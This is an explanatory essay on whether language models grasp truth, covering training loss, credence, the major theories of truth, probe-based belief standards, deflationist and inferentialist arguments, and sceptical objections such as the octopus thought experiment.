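# Whether language models can be said to understand truth

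## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. These systems now answer many factual questions correctly, can attach a confidence level to an answer, and often keep to a well-supported answer when a user or a document contradicts it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these abilities amount to understanding truth. Some think they do. Others think that no amount of training on text could produce such understanding, because text contains only words about the world. Still others hold that having a concept of truth requires knowing that a belief can be wrong, and they doubt that a model has anything like that knowledge.

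Suppose a user asks a model what water is, and it answers that water is H2O. The user asks how confident it is, and it writes "99%". The user then pastes in a document containing the claim that water is a chemical element, and the model replies that the document is mistaken. If a model can do this, what, if anything, does it understand about truth?

### Four things the model might have

A language model that gives a correct chemical formula has at least produced a true output. That alone shows little, because a label on a laboratory bottle carries the same true statement, and a program that printed formulas at random would eventually print it too.

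The model might also be able to track truth, meaning that its outputs or internal states vary with whether a statement is true, across many subjects and wordings. To test this, one would ask about HO2 as well as H2O, and about the capital of Peru as well as the composition of water, using both affirmative and negative statements. The variety matters because, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a model can be right for the wrong reasons. The test question may have appeared in its training text, or a superficial pattern may happen to correlate with the correct answers. The model's rejection of the pasted document provides a little more evidence, since a model that merely echoed the latest text in front of it would have agreed that water is an element. This evidence is weak, however, because a system that rejected every document, including correct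 ones, would also have passed the test without tracking truth.

Tracking need not involve any thought about truth. A thermometer tracks temperature without having a concept of temperature. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about knowledge: a person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow has no knowledge of wildlife. A third question is therefore whether a model has a concept of truth. What this concept requires is disputed, but it includes at least a grasp that a statement may be true or false whatever anyone says or believes. For example, until the 1780s chemists generally took water to be an element. Someone who understands that they were wrong, and that water was H2O the whole time, has a concept of truth in this minimal sense. Being able to report accurately which opinion was current in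 1750 and which is current today is not enough.

Having the concept of truth does not guarantee tracking the truth well, either. A conspiracy theorist may get most things wrong and still know what it would mean for his claims to be false.

The fourth candidate is understanding why the statement is true. An electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen, and the structure of the two kinds of atom explains why they combine in that ratio. A pupil who has memorized the formula for water has a true answer and almost certainly a concept of truth, but may know none of this. Accounts of scientific understanding differ a good deal, but under nearly all of them such a pupil would lack it.

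### How training produces the answer

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model predicts the next token. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers add up to 1, and each is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next.

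In training, the program shows the network a passage and has it estimate the next token. It then compares the estimate with an ideal one, which would give probability 1 to the token that really came next and 0 to all the others. The size of the discrepancy is the loss. The usual formula for it is

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the correct token).

For example, the passage might read "The chemical formula of water is H2O". If we treat "H2O" as a single token for simplicity, a network that gave it a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. After each comparison between the prediction and the text, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words.

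The "correct" token here is the one that the writer of the passage used. If the writer mistakenly said that water is an element, then "element" is the correct token, and training penalizes the network for expecting anything else. Truth affects this stage only insofar as people tend to write true things, or write in ways that depend on true things.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training, on examples of good replies, people's ratings of its replies, written principles, or problems whose answers a program can check. They also reward recent models for writing out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before answering. Hofweber and colleagues stress that human raters can reward a reply for being truthful as well as for being helpful or concise,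 so that the weights now change for reasons other than the distribution of words in the training text. However, raters reward what they believe to be truthful. Automatic checks, such as checking a sum or whether a program runs, are tied more closely to correctness but cover fewer subjects.

From a description like this it is tempting to conclude that the model "just predicts tokens", and that the question about truth is thereby closed. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It overlooks post-training, they argue, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. By the same reasoning an animal whose ancestors natural selection favoured for leaving offspring could do nothing except leave offspring. I would be just as hasty to infer

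 from this that a model does grasp truth. Exposing the fallacy removes one quick argument for a negative answer, and the rest depends on what trained models turn out to do.

### The probability of a word and the probability of a claim

The probabilities that a network returns estimate how often text continues with a given word, not how likely a statement is to be true. After "Water is", for example, the next word might be "wet", "essential", "a" or "H2O", and a good network spreads its probability over all of these. If it gives "H2O" a probability of 0.02, that does not mean it is 98% sure that water is not H2O. Conversely, "element" deserves a high probability after "The alchemist was certain that water was an", even though water is not an element.

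The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* adopts the view that propositions are what is true or false, and that sentences in different languages can express the same proposition equally well. For example, the proposition that Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun can be stated in English, Czech, French, Hebrew or Norwegian. Some philosophers object to propositions as dubious abstract objects, but that dispute matters little here. Many strings of words can express one claim, and a language model assigns each string its own probability, which depends on its length, language and style. A credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, in the claim itself.

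Keeling and Street allow that one could read a token probability as confidence in the very narrow proposition that this token follows that sequence. Researchers, however, credit models with confidence about films, planets and chemistry. To get from tokens to such claims, one can give the model the prompt "Water is H2O. True or false?" and take the probability of "True" as its credence, or have it write down a percentage, as in the case above. But the written "99%" is also a string of tokens that the program selected by their probabilities, and the model might write "99%" while giving "True" a probability of 0.8. Millière and Buckner call the gap between token probabilities and credence in propositions a "bridging problem". Until someone solves it, it is safest to treat "99% confident" as a description of what the model wrote.

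### Theories of truth

Whether a model could grasp truth depends in part on what there is to grasp. Philosophers of nearly every school accept some version of the equivalence schema:

The statement that p is true if and only if p.

Replacing p with "water is H2O" gives "the statement that water is H2O is true if and only if water is H2O." The right-hand side mentions only water and its composition, not chemists, textbooks or anyone's confidence. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski used a version of this schema for sentences to test theories of truth. An adequate theory of truth for a language has to imply the corresponding "if and only if" statement for each sentence of that language. Many theories can pass this test. The rival accounts differ over what, if anything, explains why the instances of the schema hold.

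Correspondence theorists explain truth as a relation between what people say or think and the way the world is. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) reconstructs from the early work of G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, a belief is true when it corresponds to a fact, and a fact is a real item made up of things and their properties. Later versions do without facts and rely on reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for, such as "water" and water. The claim that a text-trained model understands truth looks most open to challenge on these theories, because the model would have to grasp a relation between language and something outside it. Any model can write that "water" refers to water, but this does not show that it grasps the relation. The philosopher Hartry Field made much the same objection to Tarski in 1972, arguing that clauses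 of this form do not explain what makes a word refer to a thing.

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, where coherence demands more than the absence of contradiction. If this were right, a network trained on an enormous body of human writing would have access to most of what makes beliefs true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory is hard to hold without some form of idealism, on which there is little or no gap between a system of beliefs and the world. The theory also fits poorly with the minimal concept of truth described above, on which truth is independent of what everyone believes. Most people who value coherence need only the weaker idea that coherence is evidence of truth. A model that rejects the document about water because it conflicts with everything else in chemistry could be using coherence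 as evidence in this way.

The American pragmatists tied truth to inquiry. Charles Sanders Peirce identified it with the opinion people would finally settle on if they investigated far enough. William James stressed what is useful and verifiable. John Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", meaning the standing of a claim that has survived inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) notes the obvious objection to James's version that some truths are useless and some falsehoods are useful. Peirce's version holds up better, and it allows for a whole generation of chemists to be wrong, because truth depends on where inquiry would end. On a pragmatist view, a speaker would show a grasp of truth by testing a claim, defending it with reasons, and giving it up when it fails. The model in the example did defend its claim, but chemists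 did the inquiry that established the composition of water, and it is open to question how much of their practice the model shares.

Deflationists hold that there is nothing more to truth than the instances of the schema. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of Venezuelan political history, and the earth goes round the sun because of the physics of the solar system. Deflationists deny that these two truths have some further thing in common, truth, that a theory might uncover. People still need the word "true" because it lets them generalise. Someone who says "Everything Smith says is true" endorses all of Smith's statements without repeating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) says that, for most deflationists, this use is the reason we have the concept at all.

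Even if deflationism is right, whether a language model understands truth depends on whether it means anything by its words. Deflationists hold that having the concept of truth only takes mastery of the schema "it is true that p if and only if p". Models pass readily from "water is H2O" to "it is true that water is H2O" and back, and they can work out what follows if everything in a document is false, so they appear to have mastered it. But someone who uses the schema also has to understand what goes in place of p. A system to which "water is H2O" meant nothing would gain nothing from being able to add "it is true that".

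### Understanding, and two machines that predict a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for claims of the form "system S understands target T". It sorts the accounts of understanding that people already use, often without saying so, into two families, but does not defend any one account.

On model-based accounts, understanding is a matter of what a system has inside it, such as a representation whose structure matches that of the thing understood. On ability-based accounts, it is a matter of whether the system can predict, solve problems and say what would have happened if things had been different. Either kind of account can add requirements about causal history or experience. For example, causal history makes an image classifier's label "class 949" about strawberries, because people trained the classifier on pictures of strawberries. The objection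 that text-only training leaves a model out of touch with the world relies on a requirement of this kind. Someone who insists that a person who has never loved does not know what love is relies on a requirement about experience.

The question must also specify which system it is about. Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds. A base system is a type of network or algorithm, before anyone has trained a particular one. A trained system has fixed weights. An embedded system can use tools, such as a search engine, as it works. A distributed system is the model and its resources, possibly including a human, treated as one unit. If the model in the water example had looked up water online before it rejected the document, the achievement would belong to the model with its search tool. It would be little evidence about the network without the tool, and even less about language models in general.

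Their worked example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time, and the question is which of them understands falling bodies. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for a limited set of times, and on one test it gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time in seconds. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, and on the same test EQUATION is right for only 76% of the inputs.

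If understanding consists in the test score, LOOK-UP understands more than EQUATION because it scores seven points higher. Few people will be happy with that result. A model-based account favours EQUATION, which contains an explicit statement of how distance depends on time, while the table does not. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if it includes performance beyond the one test. Given a time that is not in the table, say 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return. The two kinds of account agree here for different reasons. On the ability-based account, answering the new question shows an ability that is itself the understanding, whereas on the model-based account it is indirect evidence of an internal model.

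Accounts of understanding based on ability and those based on internal models do not always agree. Chen and colleagues mention a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible configurations. Someone who cares about ability, at least on familiar routes, has some reason to say that the network understands the city, while someone who cares about the internal model has reason to deny it. Both kinds of account also have weaknesses. Internal structure is weak evidence of understanding if it has no effect on what the system does. We would hesitate to say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law understood it, whatever a brain scan showed. Ability always extends beyond the finite set of answers that anyone has checked.

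Causal history complicates the comparison of the two programs. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they link it directly to particular falling objects, including the effects of air resistance, which may support a narrow claim that it understands those cases. The description leaves out where EQUATION's formula came from. Experience gives no obvious way to choose between the two programs.

I think the verdict for EQUATION is right as far as gravity is concerned, and it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to infer understanding from accuracy.

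The program with the better grasp of why bodies fall as they do is wrong more often. Its formula is not strictly true of a stone dropped through air, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest on such idealisations or only on the accurate part of what they convey. Either way, a program can produce true outputs without understanding why they are true, and a high score for true outputs is weak evidence of that understanding.

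The example does not address the concept of truth. EQUATION fails on 24% of the inputs and LOOK-UP on 17%, and neither program, as described, has any way to detect that an answer is wrong. A physicist who used the formula outdoors could measure the fall, find that the prediction was off, and attribute the difference to air resistance. To do that, she must distinguish the distance she predicted from the actual distance.

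## The case that tracking truth is enough

The case that tracking truth is enough depends on two claims. The first is that training on text may produce internal states that vary with truth and guide what the model writes. If so, a model that has only read about falling bodies could separate what people write about the world from how the world is, even though it cannot measure a fall as a physicist can. The second claim, usually defended by appeal to deflationism, is that a system with such states that uses the word "true" correctly has nothing further to grasp. People can accept either claim without the other, and the philosophers who defend the first mostly do so to find out whether models have beliefs.

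### What a training goal leaves open

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood, because it only predicts sequences of words. A year earlier, Emily Bender and colleagues had called such models "stochastic parrots", systems that combine word forms by probability without reference to meaning. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that both arguments mistakenly infer how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is.

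Their example is an investor who cares only about her return. Nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about companies, since she needs such beliefs to choose her investments. Decision theory makes the point precisely. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome).

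Only the utilities express what the investor wants. But she cannot calculate her expected utility without probabilities, and if hers are badly wrong she will lose money.

The same point holds for evolution, where no agent has a goal in mind. Natural selection never favored true belief as such, yet humans track truth in many domains, presumably because ancestors who misjudged which plants were poisonous had fewer descendants. This argument goes a step beyond Millière and Buckner's diagnosis of the redescription fallacy, because Levinstein and Herrmann give a positive reason to take truth-tracking seriously, namely that it might help a network predict text.

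Representing what is true separately from what people believe can help a network predict text. Suppose that in a story in the training text, Anna leaves a letter on the windowsill and goes out. While the house is empty, a gust of wind blows the letter behind the radiator. The story continues, "When Anna came home she went straight to the windowsill", and a little later, "but the letter was gone". A network that tracked only what the characters believe would do badly at predicting "gone", because nobody in the story believes that the letter has moved. If it gave "gone" a probability of 0.05, its loss on that word would be about 3.0, compared with 0.22 for a network that gave it 0.8. A network that tracked only where the letter is would do badly at predicting "windowsill", because it would predict "radiator" instead.

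A sceptic can object that the narrator has told us where the letter is, so the network only has to track what one more speaker says. This objection is fair for the story but weaker for non-fiction. If forecasters predict a dry week and a river floods on Wednesday, Thursday's newspapers will report closed roads, whatever the forecasters believed. A network that has learned to connect heavy rain upstream with high water downstream could predict those reports better than one that repeats the forecast. Many writers describe the same world, and even fantasy novels usually share ordinary facts with it, such as water being wet. It may therefore also be more efficient for a network to keep one picture of that world and store each story, lie or mistaken theory as a departure from it.

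However, if everyone who writes about a subject shares a mistake, and nothing they record conflicts with it, a model predicts their writing best by reproducing the mistake. The analogy with evolution is weaker here, because an animal that misjudges a cliff may fall off it whatever other animals believe, while training penalizes a network only when its predictions differ from the text.

Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that accurate beliefs are not always useful. They cite models of strategic interaction in which misperceiving the payoffs is an advantage, and others in which an organism does better not to learn from its environment at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. They also leave room for a sceptic to reply that the states a network uses to predict text may not be the kind of thing that can be true or false of the world. So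 the argument removes an obstacle to the truth-tracking hypothesis and makes it reasonable, but does not establish that any particular model tracks truth.

### Four requirements for something like a belief

To test the hypothesis, researchers can inspect a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from those numbers. They cannot rely on bets, which economists use to find out what people believe, because a model cannot collect winnings. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

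Accuracy means that what researchers read from the representation is mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer. A representation meets this requirement if it marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and does as well on other settled facts. It fails if it is right only about half the time, which is no better than chance. If the representation encodes credences, researchers need a scoring rule that rewards honest confidence. One such rule is the Brier score, which in Herrmann and Levinstein's form gives a credence of x a score of 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A credence of 0.9 therefore scores 0.99 if the statement is true and 0.19 if it is false. The rule rewards honest confidence because someone whose real credence is p maximises her expected score by reporting x = p.

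Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. A network trained entirely on lies might draw sensible conclusions from them and be wrong about nearly everything, like the victim of Descartes's deceiving demon. They choose accuracy because it is easier to check and because true beliefs better explain why a system succeeds than reasonable ones do.

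Coherence means that the representation is consistent across logically related statements and across rewordings. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark their conjunction as true, in either order, and mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should not mark "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. If it instead assigns credences of 0.95 and 0.90 to the statements about Paris and Proust, the laws of probability require a credence between 0.85 and 0.90 in their conjunction, so 0.97 would be incoherent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent credences in "even" and "odd" still add up to 1.

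Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works for different subjects. It would hold if a single direction in the space of activations separated true from false statements about cities, numbers and plants. It would fail if the method worked for numbers but not for cities, or if the direction reversed when the subject changed. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is partly for the benefit of researchers, who want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they do not know the answers. A model that tracked truth with a different mechanism for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense.

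Use means that the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when producing its output. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then altered its activations so that it represented "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false instead of true, and it recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. The model need not be honest, since a system that aimed to deceive would also do better with true beliefs.

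To show how an accurate representation can fail the use requirement, Levinstein and Herrmann describe a man whose uncle is systematically wrong about share prices. The nephew forecasts well by reversing everything his uncle says. His forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own bad predictions. A probe might likewise extract truths from activations that a language model uses in some other way, or not at all.

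Together the requirements are demanding, but they do not fully distinguish truth from widely accepted belief. To test accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths are usually also widely believed. Both papers point out that a representation of "accepted by the scientific community" or "believed by most Westerners" could score well on such a test. It could also be fairly coherent, apply to many subjects and affect what the model writes. To distinguish it from a representation of truth, researchers would need statements on which common opinion is wrong and the right answer is known, such as popular misconceptions. Even these would not show whether the model represented truth or expert opinion.

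Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that current models meet the requirements. Probe experiments have found candidate representations, but researchers still disagree about whether these generalise well enough to meet them.

### From representation to belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take five conditions from existing theories of what makes a mental state represent something, and argue that language models meet all of them.

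One condition is that internal states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Another is that these states cause the system's behaviour. The main example for both is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

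Some theorists also require that a system reason with its representations in recognisable ways, or that relations among the representations mirror relations in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with GPT-3, an early text-only model. After a few examples that paired reddish colours with their numerical codes, it could match codes to shades of blue. It had apparently learned from text how the colours relate to one another. The remaining condition, from teleosemantics, is that a selection process favoured the states for the information they carry. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does this when it adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, and they see no reason why it should matter that these adjustments, unlike genetic mutations, are not random.

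Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether models have minds in the everyday sense, with beliefs, desires and intentions, which would also require stable dispositions to act. Programs built on language models now write and debug software over many steps, and it is natural to explain their actions by citing a goal and beliefs about the code. But the goal comes from the user's instructions, and small changes in wording can change the behaviour a good deal. They conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

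Even if a language model represents the world, it may not represent any statement as true. Othello-GPT's representation of the board can be correct or incorrect, so it has truth conditions, but this doesn't show that the network represents any statement as true. Similarly, a dog's expectation of dinner may be false, but few people would say that the dog therefore has the concept of falsity. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that belief may require a system to tag sentences as true or false and to use those tags, and they say they have no full answer about whether models do this.

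### The deflationary argument

Deflationism offers a way to take the further step. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) summarises it, everything significant about truth comes down to the role of the word "true", or of the concept, in talk and thought. A defender of language models can then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has mastered the role of "true" has the concept of truth.
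2. That role consists of the equivalence schema and the generalisations that it makes possible.
3. Some language models have mastered the schema and these generalisations.
4. Therefore, some language models have the concept of truth.

The argument is valid. If its premises are true, it also answers the objection that a model can use "true" correctly without knowing what truth really is, because truth would then have no further nature for the model to know.

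Even a concept this thin makes truth independent of opinion, because the right-hand side of the schema doesn't mention anyone's opinion. A model that accepts the schema, and also accepts that water is a compound, can conclude without a theory of truth that the chemists of 1750, who thought water was an element, believed something that was not true.

Deflationism directly supports only the second premise. The first is about what it takes to have a concept, and a deflationist could reject it by holding, for example, that only a thinker with beliefs can have concepts. The third premise holds only if the model understands the sentences that replace p, and the defender can appeal to truth-tracking to argue that it does. If the model has a representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, its use of "water is H2O" is connected to states that vary with the facts and guide its answers.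 The two arguments are stronger together because the schema provides the concept of truth and tracking gives the model something to apply it to.

The philosopher Huw Price objects that competence with the schema leaves out the norm that asserting something false is a mistake, even for a sincere speaker with good reasons. If he is right, the second premise is false.

### An inferentialist reading

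One can also explain what the model's sentences mean without appealing to states that track the world. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a sentence's meaning lies in its role in inference, within a practice in which speakers hold one another to account. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply this view to language models.

Some defenders of this view rely on what Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls material inference. From "this is an apple" a competent speaker infers "this is a fruit". Sellars and Brandom think this inference is good because of what the words mean, and doesn't need the premise that all apples are fruit, which a logician might say the speaker has left out. They also think that a person who can make the inference knows part of what "apple" means. Language models pick up such inferences from text without any built-in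 rules of logic, so the account seems to fit them well.

On the same view, calling a claim true means committing oneself to it. If someone says "Paris is in France" and a model replies "that is true", the model makes the same commitment as if it had repeated the sentence. The word also works rather like a pronoun, taking its content from an earlier sentence. The view needs this second point because people often use "true" without committing themselves. Someone who is told that the bridge is closed might reply, "if that is true, we will miss the train". The reply means that they will miss the train if the bridge is closed, and it does not commit them to the claim that the bridge is closed.

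The inferentialist can support the deflationary argument up to this point. But Arai and Tsugawa also defend a consensus theory of truth for models, on which exchanges between models and people establish what is correct. Human ratings during post-training act as sanctions within this practice. This theory is hard to combine with even a minimal concept of truth, because if every rater in 1750 had rewarded the answer that water is an element, the answer would still have been false. Brandom tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing what speakers treat as correct from what is correct, and by adding that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. That defence is harder for Arai and Tsugawa to use, because they hold that models' outputs do not describe the structure of the world.

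Arai and Tsugawa illustrate this with a thought experiment. If someone replaced every occurrence of "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to "believe" the new sentence. They conclude that nothing guarantees a connection between the model and the world. The example shows that a text-trained model depends on the reliability of its writers, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents nothing. A child whose parents lied to her about a distant country would have false beliefs, but they would still be about that country. The altered text would also still contain recipes, paint catalogues and descriptions of orchards that fit badly with rainbow-coloured apples.

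Someone who wants to say that models track truth should therefore adopt inferentialism's account of meaning without the consensus theory. Arai and Tsugawa themselves list problems for the account of meaning. For example, Brandom's theory deals in separate propositions, while a network processes continuous strings of numbers. It is also unclear whether models use concepts as his theory requires of a rational speaker.

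### Thermometers and lookup tables

If tracking truth is enough to understand it, a critic may ask why a thermometer does not qualify. One reason is that a thermometer responds to only one quantity. It also fails the use requirement, because nothing in it makes further use of the reading.

The use requirement alone does not exclude a thermostat. In an old mechanical one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. Someone who bends the strip by hand can turn on the heating in a warm room, just as researchers who alter a model's activations might change its advice about the umbrella. The thermostat fails the coherence requirement, because it has no state that corresponds to "the room is cold or the window is open" and no way to combine such claims.

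A lookup table that pairs millions of questions with correct answers is a harder case. Suppose one answer is that umbrellas keep people dry, and another is a recommendation to carry an umbrella in the rain. If someone changes the first answer to its opposite, the recommendation stays the same, because the program looks it up separately. The use requirement excludes this table because the stored fact about umbrellas doesn't affect the program's answers to related questions.

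The need for coherence also counts against a lookup table. Even 50 independent claims can be affirmed or denied in 2⁵⁰ combinations, or roughly a quadrillion. That is too many to store a verdict on each, so a system that handled them reliably would have to compute its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that switched from memorizing to computing during training on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first it scored 100% on the sums in its training data and poorly on others. Later it developed a general method and did well on new sums too. This is evidence that networks need not be lookup tables, though it comes from a small network and a narrow task.

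A database of facts with a program that draws inferences from them is harder to exclude, because a large enough one could meet all four requirements. Someone who thinks tracking is enough can accept this and say that such a system has something like beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly accept that robot vacuum cleaners may meet some of their conditions to a degree, although language models meet them to a much higher degree. Critics who reject this have to name a further requirement, such as contact with the world or a grasp of error.

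### Reciting the schema and following it

A one-line program can take any sentence and insert it into both gaps of the equivalence schema, "The statement that … is true if and only if …", but the program understands nothing. Stating a rule of inference is different from being disposed to infer by it. Lewis Carroll illustrated this difference in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise of an argument, including the premise that the conclusion follows, and still does not draw the conclusion.

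A better test would require the model to move between claims about truth and claims about other things. Suppose a card says that a shop opens at nine, is closed on Sundays and sells bread. The model learns that exactly two of these three statements are true and that the first is false. A user then asks whether she can buy bread there on Sunday. To answer no, the model has to work out which statements are true and then use them as information about the shop. If it solved many unfamiliar problems of this kind, that would be evidence that it is disposed to follow the schema.

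A system that follows the schema will also have the same credence in "the shop sells bread" as in "it is true that the shop sells bread". If its credence is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other, it does not fully follow the schema, however well it can state it. Researchers could also alter the model's internal representation of the claim about bread and check whether its answers to both versions change together.

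But a disposition may not be enough. Suppose a model follows the schema in 97 cases out of 100. We would naturally call the other three mistakes, but the model is just as disposed to do what it does in those cases. If we go only by its dispositions, we could also describe it as following a slightly different rule without error. Brandom raises this objection against any attempt to reduce norms to regularities, since a regularity in what speakers do doesn't settle what they ought to do.

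Arai and Tsugawa reply that an outside observer of the practice sees only dispositions, while the participants treat some moves as correct and others as incorrect. In post-training, though, human raters are often the ones who treat an answer as incorrect, and the model's weights change as a result. Arai and Tsugawa note that models can also rate one another. A model that gives another model's answer a low score takes part in the practice to that extent, but the score alone does not show whether the model treats the answer as false or only as one people would dislike.

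## The case that training on text gives no grasp of truth

Sceptics extend this doubt about scoring to everything a language model produces. They argue that when a model writes "that is false", it continues a text in a way that people find likely or agreeable, regardless of what is true. Their reasons variously concern belief, meaning, and what developers train a model to do, so a good reply to one often does not answer the others.

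### A world to check against

If someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", it seems to have answered a question about the Moon. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks the question was really a different one, namely which words are likely to come next given the statistics of public text. A model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and it sends Frodo Baggins back to the Shire in the same way. For a reader, the first continuation states a fact about the world, the second completes a rhyme and the third is true only in a novel. Shanahan holds that these differences are invisible at the level of what the bare model does. By "bare model" he means the network and its trained weights, without the chat program or any other software around it. His argument runs:

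1. A system has beliefs about the world, in the full sense, only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which includes revising what it holds in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare language model only estimates which words follow which, and has no access to anything outside text against which to measure them.
3. Therefore, a bare language model has no beliefs about the world.

Shanahan argues that it is a category mistake to equate knowing which words are likely to come next with knowing a fact. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, then knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

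However, the comparison does not show that a network can predict words well without knowing any facts, and the goal-and-means argument in the previous section gave a reason to doubt that it can. Shanahan considers a similar reply, that training may have produced mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He answers that such mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the text. This seems too strong if it means that no internal state could vary with the facts. A network that predicts reports of closed roads from heavy rain upstream may well have such a state.

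The argument works better as a point about the ability to check claims. When Burundi made Gitega its political capital in 2019, people who heard the news changed their minds. A bare model trained in 2018 would have kept predicting the old capital, Bujumbura, and nothing in its own operation could have revealed the change. A user could paste the news into the prompt, and the model would then answer "Gitega", but Shanahan would say that this only gives it more text. Most people outside Burundi also learned of the change from text, so the difference must be that they could check the report if they doubted it, by looking it up elsewhere, asking someone who lives there, or going to see. A bare model can do none of these by itself.

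### The octopus and the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is about meaning, which comes before belief. A system that attaches no meaning to the word "Burundi" can hardly use that word to believe anything about Burundi. Bender and Koller distinguish the form of a language, its visible marks or audible sounds, from its meaning, which relates those forms to what speakers use them to communicate. Speakers mostly communicate about things outside language.

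Their best-known example has two English speakers, alone on separate desert islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in his place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander sends him instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how his turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only imitate his earlier replies to similar messages. Later, when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

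The argument behind the story is:

1. To learn the meaning of an expression is to learn how it relates to something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form receives the expressions without the things they relate to.
3. Nobody can work out this relation from the expressions alone.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

If the conclusion holds, such a system has no grasp of truth either, because someone who doesn't know what "coconut" stands for doesn't know what would make "this coconut is ripe" true.

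The story is persuasive largely because the octopus fails, and it fails partly because it has overheard so little. A model trained on trillions of words has processed survival manuals and many accounts of bear attacks, and would probably give the islander usable advice. But Bender and Koller claim to know in advance that form is not enough, so their conclusion does not depend on the octopus failing. In their view, even excellent advice would come from a system that attached no meaning to it. A critic of this conclusion has to reject one of their premises.

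*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) challenges the idea that training text is mere form. It draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so the only thing Lucy believes about Peano is false. Yet she has still said something about Peano, so her word must refer to him. It does so because she got the name from a community that already used it for him. The words in a model's training text also come from people who used them to refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer too.

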